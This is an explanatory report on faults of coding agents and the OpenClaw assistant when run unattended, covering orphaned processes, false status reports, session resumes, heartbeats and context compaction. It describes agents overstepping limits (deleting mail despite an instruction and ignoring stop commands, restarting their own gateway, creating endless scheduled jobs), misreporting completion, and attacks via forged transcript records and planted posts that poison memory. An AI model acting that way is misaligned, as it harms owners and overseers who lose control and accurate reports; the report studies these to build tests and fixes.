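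Li and colleagues attribute this to the id belonging to the shell, not the command. The harness starts the shell, which the paper calls a wrapper, and the shell starts the command as a separate process. Ending the wrapper can therefore leave the command running as an orphan.

Codex CLI stopped its task precisely in all five runs by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. This works in a headless agent because the harness creates its own terminal session. Ctrl-C normally reaches the command as well as the shell, although a program can ignore it. Gemini CLI can list background processes but has no tool to stop them, and the ids it lists also refer to the wrapper. A model could still run `kill` in the shell, but using a listed id would probably end only the wrapper.

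A build that survives this way may overwrite the files of a new one. Because TaskStop returned success, the model is unlikely to check and will probably tell the user that the task has stopped. systemd won't kill the orphan until the service stops, and an agent that runs as a service for weeks may stop hundreds of tasks, including background loops, before then.

The fault also occurs with a person watching. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, a user asks the agent to run `sleep 300`, presses the stop button and lists the processes. The `sleep` command is still running, now under systemd. Headless operation therefore doesn't cause this kind of fault, though it does mean nobody is watching who might notice it.

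*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a better stop tool. It sends SIGTERM to the command's whole process group, waits five seconds, and sends SIGKILL if the process is still running. This covers the wrapper, the command, and helpers such as the file watchers that a development server starts. Like launchd, it would miss a child process that has moved to another group. The Cursor user suggests giving each command its own control group, which would catch that child process on Linux.

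A reliable check has to look at the process itself. In its process-control tests, *AuthorityLens* (2026) counts a worker as stopped only if its process state is "stopped" and its heartbeat, a regular sign of activity, doesn't advance during an observation period. Another of these tests requires the agent to end exactly two matching workers and leave a third process alone, which would catch a stop command that kills too many processes.

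A developer can run a similar check on any agent by having it start a background command that writes the time to a file every second, then asking it to stop the task. If the file keeps growing after that, the stop failed, whatever the tool reported.

### What five runs out of five can show

Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range in which a true rate probably lies. When all *n* runs give the same result, the lower end of the 95% interval is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which is 0.57 for five runs. Five results out of five are therefore compatible with something that happens only 57% of the time, so the researchers report that no exception occurred in five runs and never that a result always holds.

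This limit matters more for Codex CLI's successes than for TaskStop's failures. A single run is enough to prove that TaskStop can report a false success, and the other four make a set-up error unlikely. Codex CLI's five successes are compatible with a stop that fails up to 43% of the time. By the same formula, it would take 73 successes in a row to raise the lower bound on its success rate to 95%.

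The interval also covers only chance variation between repeats of one test. Chance is probably not the main uncertainty, because a script issues the same calls each time and the paper treats scripted runs as deterministic. A different command, version or operating system might give a different result, which repeating the same script fifty times wouldn't reveal. Scripted runs also don't measure how often a real model would use the stop tool, so they can't be used to estimate how many orphans a working agent leaves behind.

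### Other false statuses

A harness can also report that a task is running after it has finished. *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, describes a status command that keeps returning "RUNNING" for background commands that have ended. The fault is intermittent, but once it affects a command, that command's status stays wrong. The agent then polls for five to ten minutes or more, until the user cancels, pastes in the output and tells it to continue. In a headless run nobody would be there to intervene, so the agent might poll until it reached a time limit, if it had one.

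Another user of that forum reports a similar problem with Google's coding tool Antigravity, in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. The tests print "49 passed", but the task still appears as running, and the stop button has no visible effect.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can record unfinished work as complete. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) traces this to a rule in the source code. If the model replies with text and no tool call, OpenHands sets the run's status to FINISHED, which its code defines as having completed the task. A separate status, STUCK, is for runs that can't proceed. If the model wrote that it would run the tests next but didn't call a tool, the run would end as FINISHED. A developer at a terminal would read the message and type "go on", but a scheduler that relied on the status would record a success.

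### What came back after a resume

Coding agents save each session as a transcript, which the harness loads back into the model's input when the session resumes. According to Li and colleagues, this restores the session's text but not its live state. For example, if the transcript ends with the agent starting a web server and the container then restarts, the resumed model's input still shows the server as running, although the restart stopped it.

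The permission mode wasn't restored either, in any of the three runs, although the researchers had expected from the documentation that it would be. With only three runs, the lower bound on the rate of this failure is 0.44. Losing the mode is safer, since a session that once ran without approval checks won't resume without them unnoticed. But a supervisor's start command has to set the mode every time. If a developer had set it by hand in the first session, a restart would restore the conversation but not the mode. The agent might then wait for approval, or receive a refusal, for an action it had performed an hour earlier. A test that runs the agent once from start to finish would miss this.

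Claude Code also kept a scheduled task when the session resumed, but the task didn't run during the 200 seconds the researchers watched in headless mode. They give no cause. The headless run may have exited after finishing its prompt, leaving no running agent to act on the schedule stored inside it. The task might also have started after the 200 seconds. In either case, a task's presence in the agent's list of schedules doesn't show that it will run, so the developer has to check for the task's output.

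The transcript is an ordinary file, and the harnesses didn't check who had written it. When the researchers added a false record in the transcript's format, all three harnesses loaded it as a message from the user, in 24 of 24 runs. They ignored a record in the wrong format in 18 of 18 runs. The researchers had used the wrong format by mistake in their first attempt, and without a second test the harnesses would have seemed to protect the file. The researchers don't consider the false record an exploit, because adding it requires write access to the user's files. On a server, though, other jobs often run under the same account as the agent, and nobody reads the history before an unattended session resumes.

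The paper also argues that these agents have no built-in stop signal with a grace period, so a user can kill one but can't ask it to finish safely. If a kill interrupts an action, the agent may run that action again when it resumes. The researchers based this argument on the products' design and didn't test it. A supervisor's SIGTERM would help only if the harness used the grace period to record which actions it had completed.

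### No memory limit

Li and colleagues found in three of three runs that the agents offered no memory limit, no policy for running out of memory, and no tool that reports memory use. The only limit is the one that the host or container imposes. When memory runs out, the kernel kills a process under its own rules, which might be a test run or the harness itself, partway through an action. The researchers didn't trigger this, so how each agent would recover is unknown.

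A container often has much less memory than a developer's laptop, and the harness shares it with every build, test and browser that the agent starts. In a container, the Linux command `free` normally shows the whole machine's memory, not the container's limit. An agent that uses it to check available memory might see 64 GB, start eight test workers, and exceed a limit of 4 GB.

If the kernel kills one test worker for lack of memory while the agent is running in a terminal, the agent can read "Killed" and try again with fewer workers. Under systemd, the same test run could stop the agent too, because systemd by default stops a whole service if the kernel kills any of its processes for lack of memory.

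The memory experiment also showed that, under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys. A developer whose scheduled agent can't find its key may well add the key to the service's environment, which also exposes it to other programs under that account. When asked to read such a secret, a real model printed the value in all five Codex CLI runs and four of five Claude Code runs, and masked it in every Gemini CLI run. Under a supervisor, anything the agent prints usually goes into a log, where the key could remain for months.

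### Bugs that users reported

These experiments show how a fault works but not how often users encounter it. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) examined bugs that users of the same three tools had reported on GitHub. The researchers collected reports that the tools' developers had labelled as bugs and that were closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates, obsolete problems, test entries and reports that didn't describe a real defect. Two of them made these decisions independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

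This left 3,864 bugs, of which 2,343 were in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. The researchers read 200 reports for each tool to develop a set of categories, then labelled the rest. Each bug received one root cause and, separately, one symptom. These are the causes closest to the four conditions of deployment:

| Root cause | Condition | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Time, memory and context limits | Environment | 313 |
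| Operating system or platform restrictions | Environment | 154 |
| Paths and directories | Environment | 132 |
| Environment variables | Environment | 127 |
| Differences between shells | Environment | 118 |
| Sessions that didn't persist | Persistence | 99 |
| Process control | Lifecycle | 95 |
| Insufficient permissions | Permission | 85 |

Together they make up about 29% of the bugs, while faults in the model's reasoning or behaviour account for 10%. In one environment case, Claude Code failed on an Ubuntu machine with the message "node: bad option" because the machine had an unsupported version of Node.js, which Claude Code runs on. Most of the 29% probably occurred in ordinary terminal sessions, so the figure shows how sensitive these tools are to their surroundings but doesn't measure how often they fail under a supervisor.

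The row for limits includes 121 timeouts and 29 endless loops. The other 163 bugs involve either a machine running out of memory or a conversation outgrowing the context window, which is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The row combines these two causes, so the number of bugs caused by machine memory alone is unknown.

The symptoms include false statuses. In 151 bugs, the tool displayed a message that didn't match what had happened, and in another 45 it reported an action it hadn't performed. TaskStop's false success would belong in the first group if a user noticed it.

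The 95 process-control bugs are probably an undercount, because users report the faults they notice. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes test processes that kept running, with high processor use, after the user had closed the editor. The Antigravity user likewise found leftover processes in a list of programs that were using a lot of processor time. An orphaned process that sits idle and holds a port doesn't slow anything down, so its owner may never look for it. Faults in how the terminal displays text, by contrast, are visible to everyone who uses the tool, but they don't matter in a headless run.

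Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this bias. They suggest that developers report failures that block their work but often tolerate or correct poor model output, which would make the model's 10% share too low. Their filtering may have introduced another bias. They removed reports caused by users' configuration errors, and a maintainer could easily classify an agent's failure to find its tools under launchd as one of those errors. They also didn't reproduce the bugs, so they inferred the causes from each report and its discussion.

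The counts aren't failure rates either. Nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble, and because the researchers removed duplicates, a bug that affected thousands of people counts once. The symptom category that includes scheduled actions has only 53 bugs (1.4% of the total). This may be because scheduled runs rarely fail, or because few people had scheduled a coding agent by the end of 2025. Many scheduled runs may also have failed overnight without anyone tracing the missing results to the tool.

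## Always-on agents: scheduled tasks, background loops and self-restarts

A coding agent usually starts when a developer gives it a task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, runs continuously as a daemon and can act without a message from its owner. Faults in how it wakes, waits or restarts therefore affect its everyday use.

### The gateway, the heartbeat and scheduled jobs

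OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, connects a model of the user's choice to chat apps such as Telegram and Discord, to tools and files, and to a scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Daemon*, the gateway can run as a service under launchd, systemd or the Windows Task Scheduler. The owner talks to the agent in its main session. The agent's instructions and long-term memory are text files that the agent can edit.

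Two mechanisms, the heartbeat and the scheduled job, can start a turn when nobody has written to the agent. For the heartbeat, the gateway prompts the model in the main session, every 30 minutes by default, to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed phrase that the gateway hides from the user. A scheduled job runs at a set time and can have its own session. OpenClaw has called these "cron jobs", but its own scheduler runs them, not the system's cron.

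That scheduler is part of the gateway process. If the gateway stops, so do the heartbeats and the scheduled jobs, including any job meant to check that the gateway is working. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, scheduled heartbeats have no separate fallback timer, so an owner who turns off scheduled jobs also turns off the heartbeats, and the only notice is a warning in the log.

### Six agents and the people who restarted their jobs

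*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. Each had its own rented virtual machine with a 20 GB disk and could use Discord, email and an unrestricted shell. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent the agents ordinary and hostile requests. The study looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen.

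Scheduled tasks often failed to start. Some of the agents had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days, and an upgrade on 10 February fixed only part of the problem. When people noticed that a task hadn't run, they restarted the job or sent the agent a message such as "check email". Shapira and colleagues report that most of the actions that looked autonomous still involved some human oversight.

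A list of the tasks these agents completed would therefore overstate what they could do alone, because they would not have completed many of them on a server that nobody was watching.

An agent named Ash had a job that checked its email. A researcher complained on Discord that Ash kept describing the researcher's emails as empty. Ash checked its log and reported that the job had last run more than ten hours earlier. It then switched to another email tool and answered a test message within minutes. The diagnosis is Ash's own, and it changed during the conversation from a stopped job to a hung command-line tool. Either way, Ash began the repair only because a person complained. An alarm based on the age of the last successful run, which GitLab also lacked, could have caught the problem sooner.

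The scheduler's faults don't fully explain the agents' dependence on people. An agent could have written a list of steps into the file its heartbeat reads and worked through them every half hour. The agents rarely did this, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. After the upgrade, the researchers still hadn't seen an agent use the heartbeat this way without explicit instructions. Newer models may use the scheduler more readily.

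### Requests that never finished

Human involvement also made a loop look more autonomous than it was. A user was stepping in every few messages to keep two agents replying to each other. The agents seemed to be stuck, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The researchers then made four attempts to produce a real loop.

In the first, someone who didn't own Ash asked it to check its files for recent changes and to continue until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the second, the same person asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two endlessly looping shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes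 that would be hard to kill later, but it then offered to build a larger version and left the two scripts running.

The two requests sound alike, but only the first had a stopping condition, so a test that used only that request would have passed. A person watching a file eventually stops, whereas a background script without one runs until something kills it.

On the third attempt, an agent named Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself, and posted its source code to compare with the supposed copy. It realized its mistake after about six minutes.

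The loop started on the fourth attempt, when the user told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux created a scheduled job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

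Sixty thousand tokens is a small amount for nine days. George Zhang (2026), in *Heartbeat*, a code change that reduces heartbeats' token use, estimates that a single heartbeat carrying the main session's full history uses about 100,000 tokens. At that size, an agent with a heartbeat every 30 minutes would process 4.8 million tokens a day while otherwise idle. The two figures may not be comparable, because Shapira and colleagues don't specify whether theirs includes the history that a model rereads on every turn. Still, normal heartbeats could easily use more tokens than the loop the researchers set out to create.

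The leftover scripts and the leftover job need different clean-up. A reboot ends a shell loop, but OpenClaw keeps its scheduled jobs on disk, so they resume when the gateway restarts. Asking the agent to stop a script may not work, since Claude Code's stop command left the process running. A simple test for leftovers is to ask an agent to watch something, end the conversation, and then list the machine's processes and scheduled jobs an hour later. Giving every job an end date or a maximum number of runs would limit the damage from forgotten jobs.

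### A repair that ended its own session

An always-on agent can also be asked to fix the service it runs on. *SAFECLAW-R* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in OpenClaw's terminal interface. A user wanted to pair a Telegram account with the agent. Pairing normally generates a code, which someone then approves with a command. The user supplied the code, but OpenClaw listed no pending requests, even though Telegram messages were arriving. To fix this, the agent ran `openclaw gateway restart`, and the session ended at once.

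The user's account was already on the list of permitted senders, so it didn't need pairing and there was no request to approve. Nothing had been broken, and the restart also disconnected everyone else, because the terminal interface, the web chat and the messaging apps all connect through the gateway.

The paper calls the helper "the operator", but its fix makes sense only if the agent ran the command. An agent's shell is a child process of the gateway, and the restart command is a child of that shell. When the gateway stops, the session waiting for the result stops too, so the agent can't check whether the gateway came back. The model might also repeat the interrupted restart when the session resumes. A person who ran the same command in a separate terminal could still read any error.

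Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests such as "fix Telegram" or "update OpenClaw" could lead to the same outcome. Their system, SafeClaw-R, checks each risky action before it runs. For restarts, it requires the agent to run inside tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive independently of whatever opened them. The agent is then no longer a child process of the gateway, so it survives the restart and can confirm that the gateway is working, but other users still lose their connections.

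Where tmux starts also matters. If the agent opens tmux from inside a systemd service, tmux normally stays in that service's control group and is killed when the service stops. An owner can avoid this by starting tmux from a login session. The paper doesn't report repeated trials of the fix, but anyone can test it by asking the agent to restart its own gateway and then sending it another message.

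OpenClaw now also offers `openclaw gateway restart --safe`. Unlike the plain restart command, it makes the gateway wait until active work has finished and then restart once, which should give the agent time to complete its reply. A stuck task can delay a safe restart indefinitely, so there is an option to skip the wait.

### How the developers adapted the gateway to launchd

OpenClaw's repository records many faults that appeared only when launchd ran the gateway, several of them caused by missing settings. According to a fix credited to the contributor Clawborn, all HTTPS requests failed under launchd, although the same gateway worked in a terminal. The service lacked the path to the Mac's security certificates, which the fix added.

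*fix(daemon): stabilize LaunchAgent restart and proxy env passthrough (#27276)*, by frankekn and gumadeiras, dealt with a similar gap. Many company networks allow web traffic only through a proxy server, whose address is set in variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Under launchd the gateway doesn't inherit these variables, so it may be unable to reach its model. The change copies them into the service's settings. For API keys and other values, OpenClaw's *Env vars and .env loading* describes a file in its own folder that the gateway reads however it starts.

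The same change altered the restart policy. launchd had been restarting the gateway whenever it exited, and now it would do so only after a crash, with at least five seconds between starts. This five-second minimum allowed faster restarts than launchd's default of ten seconds, although the developers presented it as a limit on the restart rate.

The next commit, OpenClaw's *fix(daemon): keep launchd KeepAlive while preserving restart hardening*, removed both parts of the policy and kept the proxy variables. A likely reason is that the gateway sometimes restarts itself by exiting with code 0 and relying on launchd to start it again, and a crash-only policy would leave it down after such an exit. A changelog entry from 8 March, in OpenClaw (2026), records that the gateway switched to exiting and relying on launchd because its earlier attempts to restart itself through launchd could leave the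 service unloaded. By then, the minimum interval was one second.

Restarting on every exit can also cause problems, since a gateway with a broken configuration could crash and restart all night. The OpenClaw Mac app can instead run the gateway as its own child process and limit the restarts. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, the app waits 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds between attempts, and gives up after five fast failures. The owner then has a stopped assistant and an error message, which is easier to diagnose than a service that runs briefly every few seconds.

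Change #27276 also split the restart command into several steps. The old version told launchd to kill the gateway and start it again in a single step. The new one removed the service from launchd's list, waited up to ten seconds for the old process to exit, then added the service back and started it. The developers wrote a test that installed a small program as a service under the real launchd, restarted it, and checked that it was running with a new process ID.

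The sequence later left some users with a dead gateway. A subsequent fix, OpenClaw's *fix(daemon): replace bootout with kickstart -k for launchd restarts on macOS*, lists a restart from an agent's session among the triggers. In that case the restart command was a descendant of the gateway, and the first step probably killed the command before it could add the service back. launchd couldn't restart a service that was no longer on its list, so the owner had to reinstall it by hand. The developers went back to the single step, and they now use a separate helper process for restarts that begin inside the gateway.

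The test had missed this because it restarted the service from outside, as a developer in a terminal would. It ran under the real supervisor, but the stand-in program only stayed alive and could never issue its own restart command. To catch the fault, the test would have needed the service itself to issue that command.

The same code had other faults. scoootscooob (2026) found that launchd could keep the service marked as disabled after removing it, so adding it back failed silently. OpenClaw's fix for detecting supervisors addresses a gateway that looked for variables launchd doesn't set. The gateway therefore acted as if it had no supervisor, started its own replacement and exited. launchd would then probably have started another copy, and the two would have competed for the same port.

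OpenClaw warns owners not to create their own launchd jobs for updating or restarting the gateway, because such jobs can cause restart loops. An agent asked to "keep OpenClaw up to date" could easily create one. An update that replaces certain builds of the program that runs the gateway may also reset that program's Full Disk Access, while System Settings still shows the access as enabled.

### What a background turn leaves in memory

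Even a heartbeat that runs on time and reports nothing can change the agent's later answers. Suppose an agent checks its owner's email in the background and reads a message recommending a particular version of some software. The owner never sees the message. Days later the owner asks the agent to install that software, and the agent picks the recommended version, which has a known security hole.

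*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw. The heartbeat shares the main session, so whatever the agent reads during a heartbeat becomes part of the history for the owner's next request. If the agent then saves notes from the session, that information can enter its long-term memory files, often without a record of its source.

The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted false posts there. Some recommended vulnerable software versions or risky financial products, and others cited papers that didn't exist. None contained hidden instructions to the agents. Five agents with different personalities, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats.

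When the owner asked the question immediately afterwards in the same session, the false post misled the most susceptible agents up to 61% of the time. Agreement among the commenters had more influence than the status of the person posting. An agent configured to be sceptical was misled at most 17% of the time.

In the next two experiments, the owner asked the agent to save what it had learned, then started a new session and asked a related question. The agent had read either the false post alone or a feed of 20 posts that included it. These are the results without web search:

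| How the owner asked the agent to save | Saved, one post | Misled later, one post | Saved, 20 posts | Misled later, 20 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't ask | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Instruction naming the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The columns for 20 posts are closer to ordinary use, and their rates are much lower. These rates are also uncertain, because the percentages fit only 45 runs per row (five agents and nine false claims), and 18% of 45 runs has a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 31%. Access to web search reduced the highest rate from 76% to 42% for a single post and from 18% to 11% for 20 posts. The agent decided whether to search, and sometimes it didn't.

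The top row is reassuring, since no false claim reached long-term memory unless the owner asked the agent to save something. But OpenClaw also automatically prompts the model to save notes before it compacts a long session by replacing older history with a summary. An agent that runs for weeks will compact its history many times, and these experiments didn't measure the effect of those automatic saves separately.

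On 16 February, a proposed fix removed heartbeats from the session's history if the agent had found nothing to report. This probably helps in the quietest cases, although the researchers didn't repeat their measurements. Zhang and colleagues argue that the main risk remains because background material still enters the shared session. For example, when a heartbeat alerts the owner to one email, the text of the other emails it read may stay in the history.

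George Zhang's change of 14 March goes further by adding an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. The stated reason was to cut token use from about 100,000 per heartbeat to between 2,000 and 5,000, but the option also keeps background reading out of the owner's conversation. A fresh session has no record of what the owner was just working on, however, and the agent could still write a false claim into the memory files, which all its sessions share. The option was off by default in the documentation as of October 2026.

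The default prompt has also changed. In January, the version in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) included the open-ended instruction "Consider outstanding tasks." The current prompt has instructions not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and to put recurring work in scheduled jobs. An agent with default settings should therefore read less outside material in its main session than the agents in the study did. Owners who have added inbox or news checks to the heartbeat can test their set-up by placing a harmless false fact where the heartbeat will read it, waiting a day, and asking about it in a new session.

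## Agents that lost earlier context: idle sessions and a large inbox

For about two weeks in spring 2026, Claude Code sessions lost earlier context if users left them idle for more than an hour. The model's earlier edits and commands remained in context, but the harness kept removing the reasoning behind them. A short test session would never have shown the fault, because it appeared only after an hour's break followed by several more messages.

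Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from 23 April 2026, traces the fault to a change meant to save money. The saving depended on prompt caching.

### Prompt caching

Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with every request, and most of it is the same as in the previous request. With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier work on the unchanged part. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the match must be exact from the start of the request, so the provider has to reprocess everything after any change.

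The cache also expires after five minutes without use, or after an hour at a higher price, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. For Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models the bug affected, a million tokens of input cost $0.50 to read from the cache and $10 to process and store for an hour. For 200,000 tokens of history, that is $0.10 per request if the history is still in the cache and $2 if it isn't.

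An agent may send dozens of requests for one task, so these savings add up. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude Code engineer who wrote that the team builds its entire harness around prompt caching, and that frequent cache hits help it offer subscribers more generous usage limits.

### The bug, turn by turn

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour's break the cache has expired, so the next request is expensive anyway. Anthropic's engineers decided to shorten that one request by leaving out old reasoning, after which Claude Code would go back to sending the full history.

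To do this, Claude Code used an API setting that clears reasoning and keeps only the most recent block. It should have sent the setting once. Because of the bug, it sent the setting with every request after the break. Suppose a user comes back to a session after nine turns:

| Request | Reasoning the model should receive | Reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 10, the first after the break | Turn 9 only | Turn 9 only |
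| Turn 11 | Full history | Turn 10 only |
| Turn 12 | Full history | Turn 11 only |
| Turn 13 | Full history | Turn 12 only |

The problem got worse if the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool. Claude Code counted the message as a new turn, and the model lost even its reasoning about the task it was still doing.

For example, a model might work out in turn 10 that a failing test depends on the machine's time zone, and so leave the date code alone. By turn 12, its history shows that it read the date code and didn't change it, but not why. It might then investigate the same test again, or change code that was already correct. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. These symptoms fit the finding in *Plans Don't Persist* (2026) that agents retain a plan only while its text stays in their context.

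The bug also used up subscribers' allowances. Each time the API removed a block of reasoning, the request stopped matching the cached version, which invalidated the cache from that point on, as Anthropic's *Context editing* explains. The higher price for uncached input should have applied once, after the break, but it applied repeatedly. In the worst case, with none of the 200,000 tokens matching, each request's input would cost 20 times as much as it should. Anthropic believes this is why some users reported that their limits were running out too fast, but it gives no figures.

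A developer who starts a new session for every task would rarely have encountered this bug. An agent that runs as a service may wait hours between messages, so it would cross the one-hour threshold every day and then stay in the faulty state, probably until something restarted the process.

### Why the checks missed it

Anthropic shipped the change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April. It had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and dogfooding, in which staff used the product for their own work.

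Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One was an internal server-side experiment with message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the builds that customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The complaints seemed to describe one broad, inconsistent decline because two other changes also made answers worse for some users. The default reasoning effort was lower from 4 March to 7 April, and an instruction to keep replies short was in place from 16 to 20 April.

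A test for this bug has to move the clock forward by an hour, resume the session and send at least two messages. The first reply can't reveal the bug, because clearing was correct only for that request. The API's responses include the number of reasoning turns cleared, so the test can check that this number is zero in every response after the first.

The engineer quoted by Willison also wrote that the team runs alerts on its cache hit rate. The postmortem doesn't mention whether any of them went off. A fault limited to sessions resumed after a long break might barely change the overall rate, so a separate hit rate for those sessions would be more sensitive to it.

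A standard benchmark might have missed the loss of reasoning too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) removed earlier reasoning from agents' histories before each summary and measured how well the agents could reproduce research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's did not fall, so a harness change that is harmless with one model may hurt another. These results are consistent with the users' complaints, because the experiment removed reasoning only occasionally, while the bug removed it on every turn.

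Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and announced changes to its process. More of its staff will use the exact public build. Its automated code reviewer will be able to read related repositories, because it found the bug when engineers reran it with that extra code using Opus 4.7, though not Opus 4.6. Changes that might make the model less capable will get broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods, which are longer trials before wide release. A soak period would catch a bug like this only if some test sessions sit idle long enough to reach the one-hour threshold.

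An idle session can still lose part of its history by design. For example, Claude Code can now compact a long conversation that the user has left idle.

### How a larger inbox removes an instruction

Compaction usually happens when a conversation approaches a token limit. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary.

Suppose an agent reads emails that average 340 tokens each, and its harness compacts the history into a summary at 100,000 tokens. The owner tells it, "Suggest what to delete, but don't delete anything until I say so." A test inbox of 50 emails takes up only 17,000 tokens, so compaction never happens and the instruction stays in every request. In an inbox of 460 emails, the agent reaches the limit after about 290. A 550-token summary would be about 180 times shorter than the history it replaces and would have to cover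 hundreds of emails and the agent's progress, so it could easily omit the condition about waiting. If it describes the task as "deleting old promotional emails", the next request contains no instruction to wait.

Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta according to Fortune (2026), described a similar failure on 23 February 2026. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked well on a "toy inbox", but that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

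The screenshot Yue posted shows the agent running one mail command after another. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and by 6:03 had told it three times to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone, and ran to the Mac mini to kill its processes.

### What is known about Yue's inbox

Almost everything known about this incident comes from Yue's own posts and screenshot. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it couldn't independently verify what happened to the inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is based on a single press report and says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

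Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* goes further and puts the loss at hundreds of emails, as does OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. The posts that Windows Central quotes contain no number, and the OECD entry draws on news reports, so the entry isn't independent confirmation. A comment in one of the agent's commands refers to moving mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover the messages.

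The cause is also Yue's own diagnosis. Confirming it would require checking whether the instruction was missing from the summary that OpenClaw wrote. Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction that turned up in the agent's files, and wondered afterwards whether one had remained. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. Either could have combined with a lost instruction. The agent later apologised and admitted breaking the rule, but this is weak evidence of what was in its context during the deletions, since Yue's complaint would have reminded it of the rule.

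Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built a repeatable version of the situation. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message, such as "Keep going", that did not authorise any deletion.

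The researchers let the agent reach compaction 20 times and continued from each summary with five different phrases, for 100 sessions. No session had deletions before compaction, and 30 had them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and two of those (8%) had deletions. It lost the instruction in the other 75, and 28 of those (37%) had deletions. This supports Yue's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment used a different inbox and had no leftover instructions. The 100 sessions also share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 independent runs.

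### How often rules disappear

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules on seven models. Each episode began with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. The agent then worked through harmless tasks, which built up a long history. At the end, it was asked to do something the rule prohibited, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's final tool call would have had the prohibited effect, without executing the call.

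Chen ran each task three times per model under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes. These are the rates at which the agents broke the rules in three of those conditions:

| Model | Rule still in the history | After compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
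| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

Chen argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, citing DeepSeek's 59% against 37%. Each figure comes from only 27 episodes, and the 95% Wilson intervals (roughly 41% to 75% and 22% to 56%) overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The evidence for the main effect is much stronger. In a second run with five of the models, Chen repeated each task six times instead of three and found an increase of 37 percentage points after compaction, with an interval of 31 to 43.

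The failures depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Across the same five models, including episodes in which Chen also tried to get the rule deleted, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. The model that wrote the summary also had a large effect. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's, with 15 episodes for each. Anthropic's development kit lets developers choose a cheaper model for summaries, which may also change how well the agent follows its rules.

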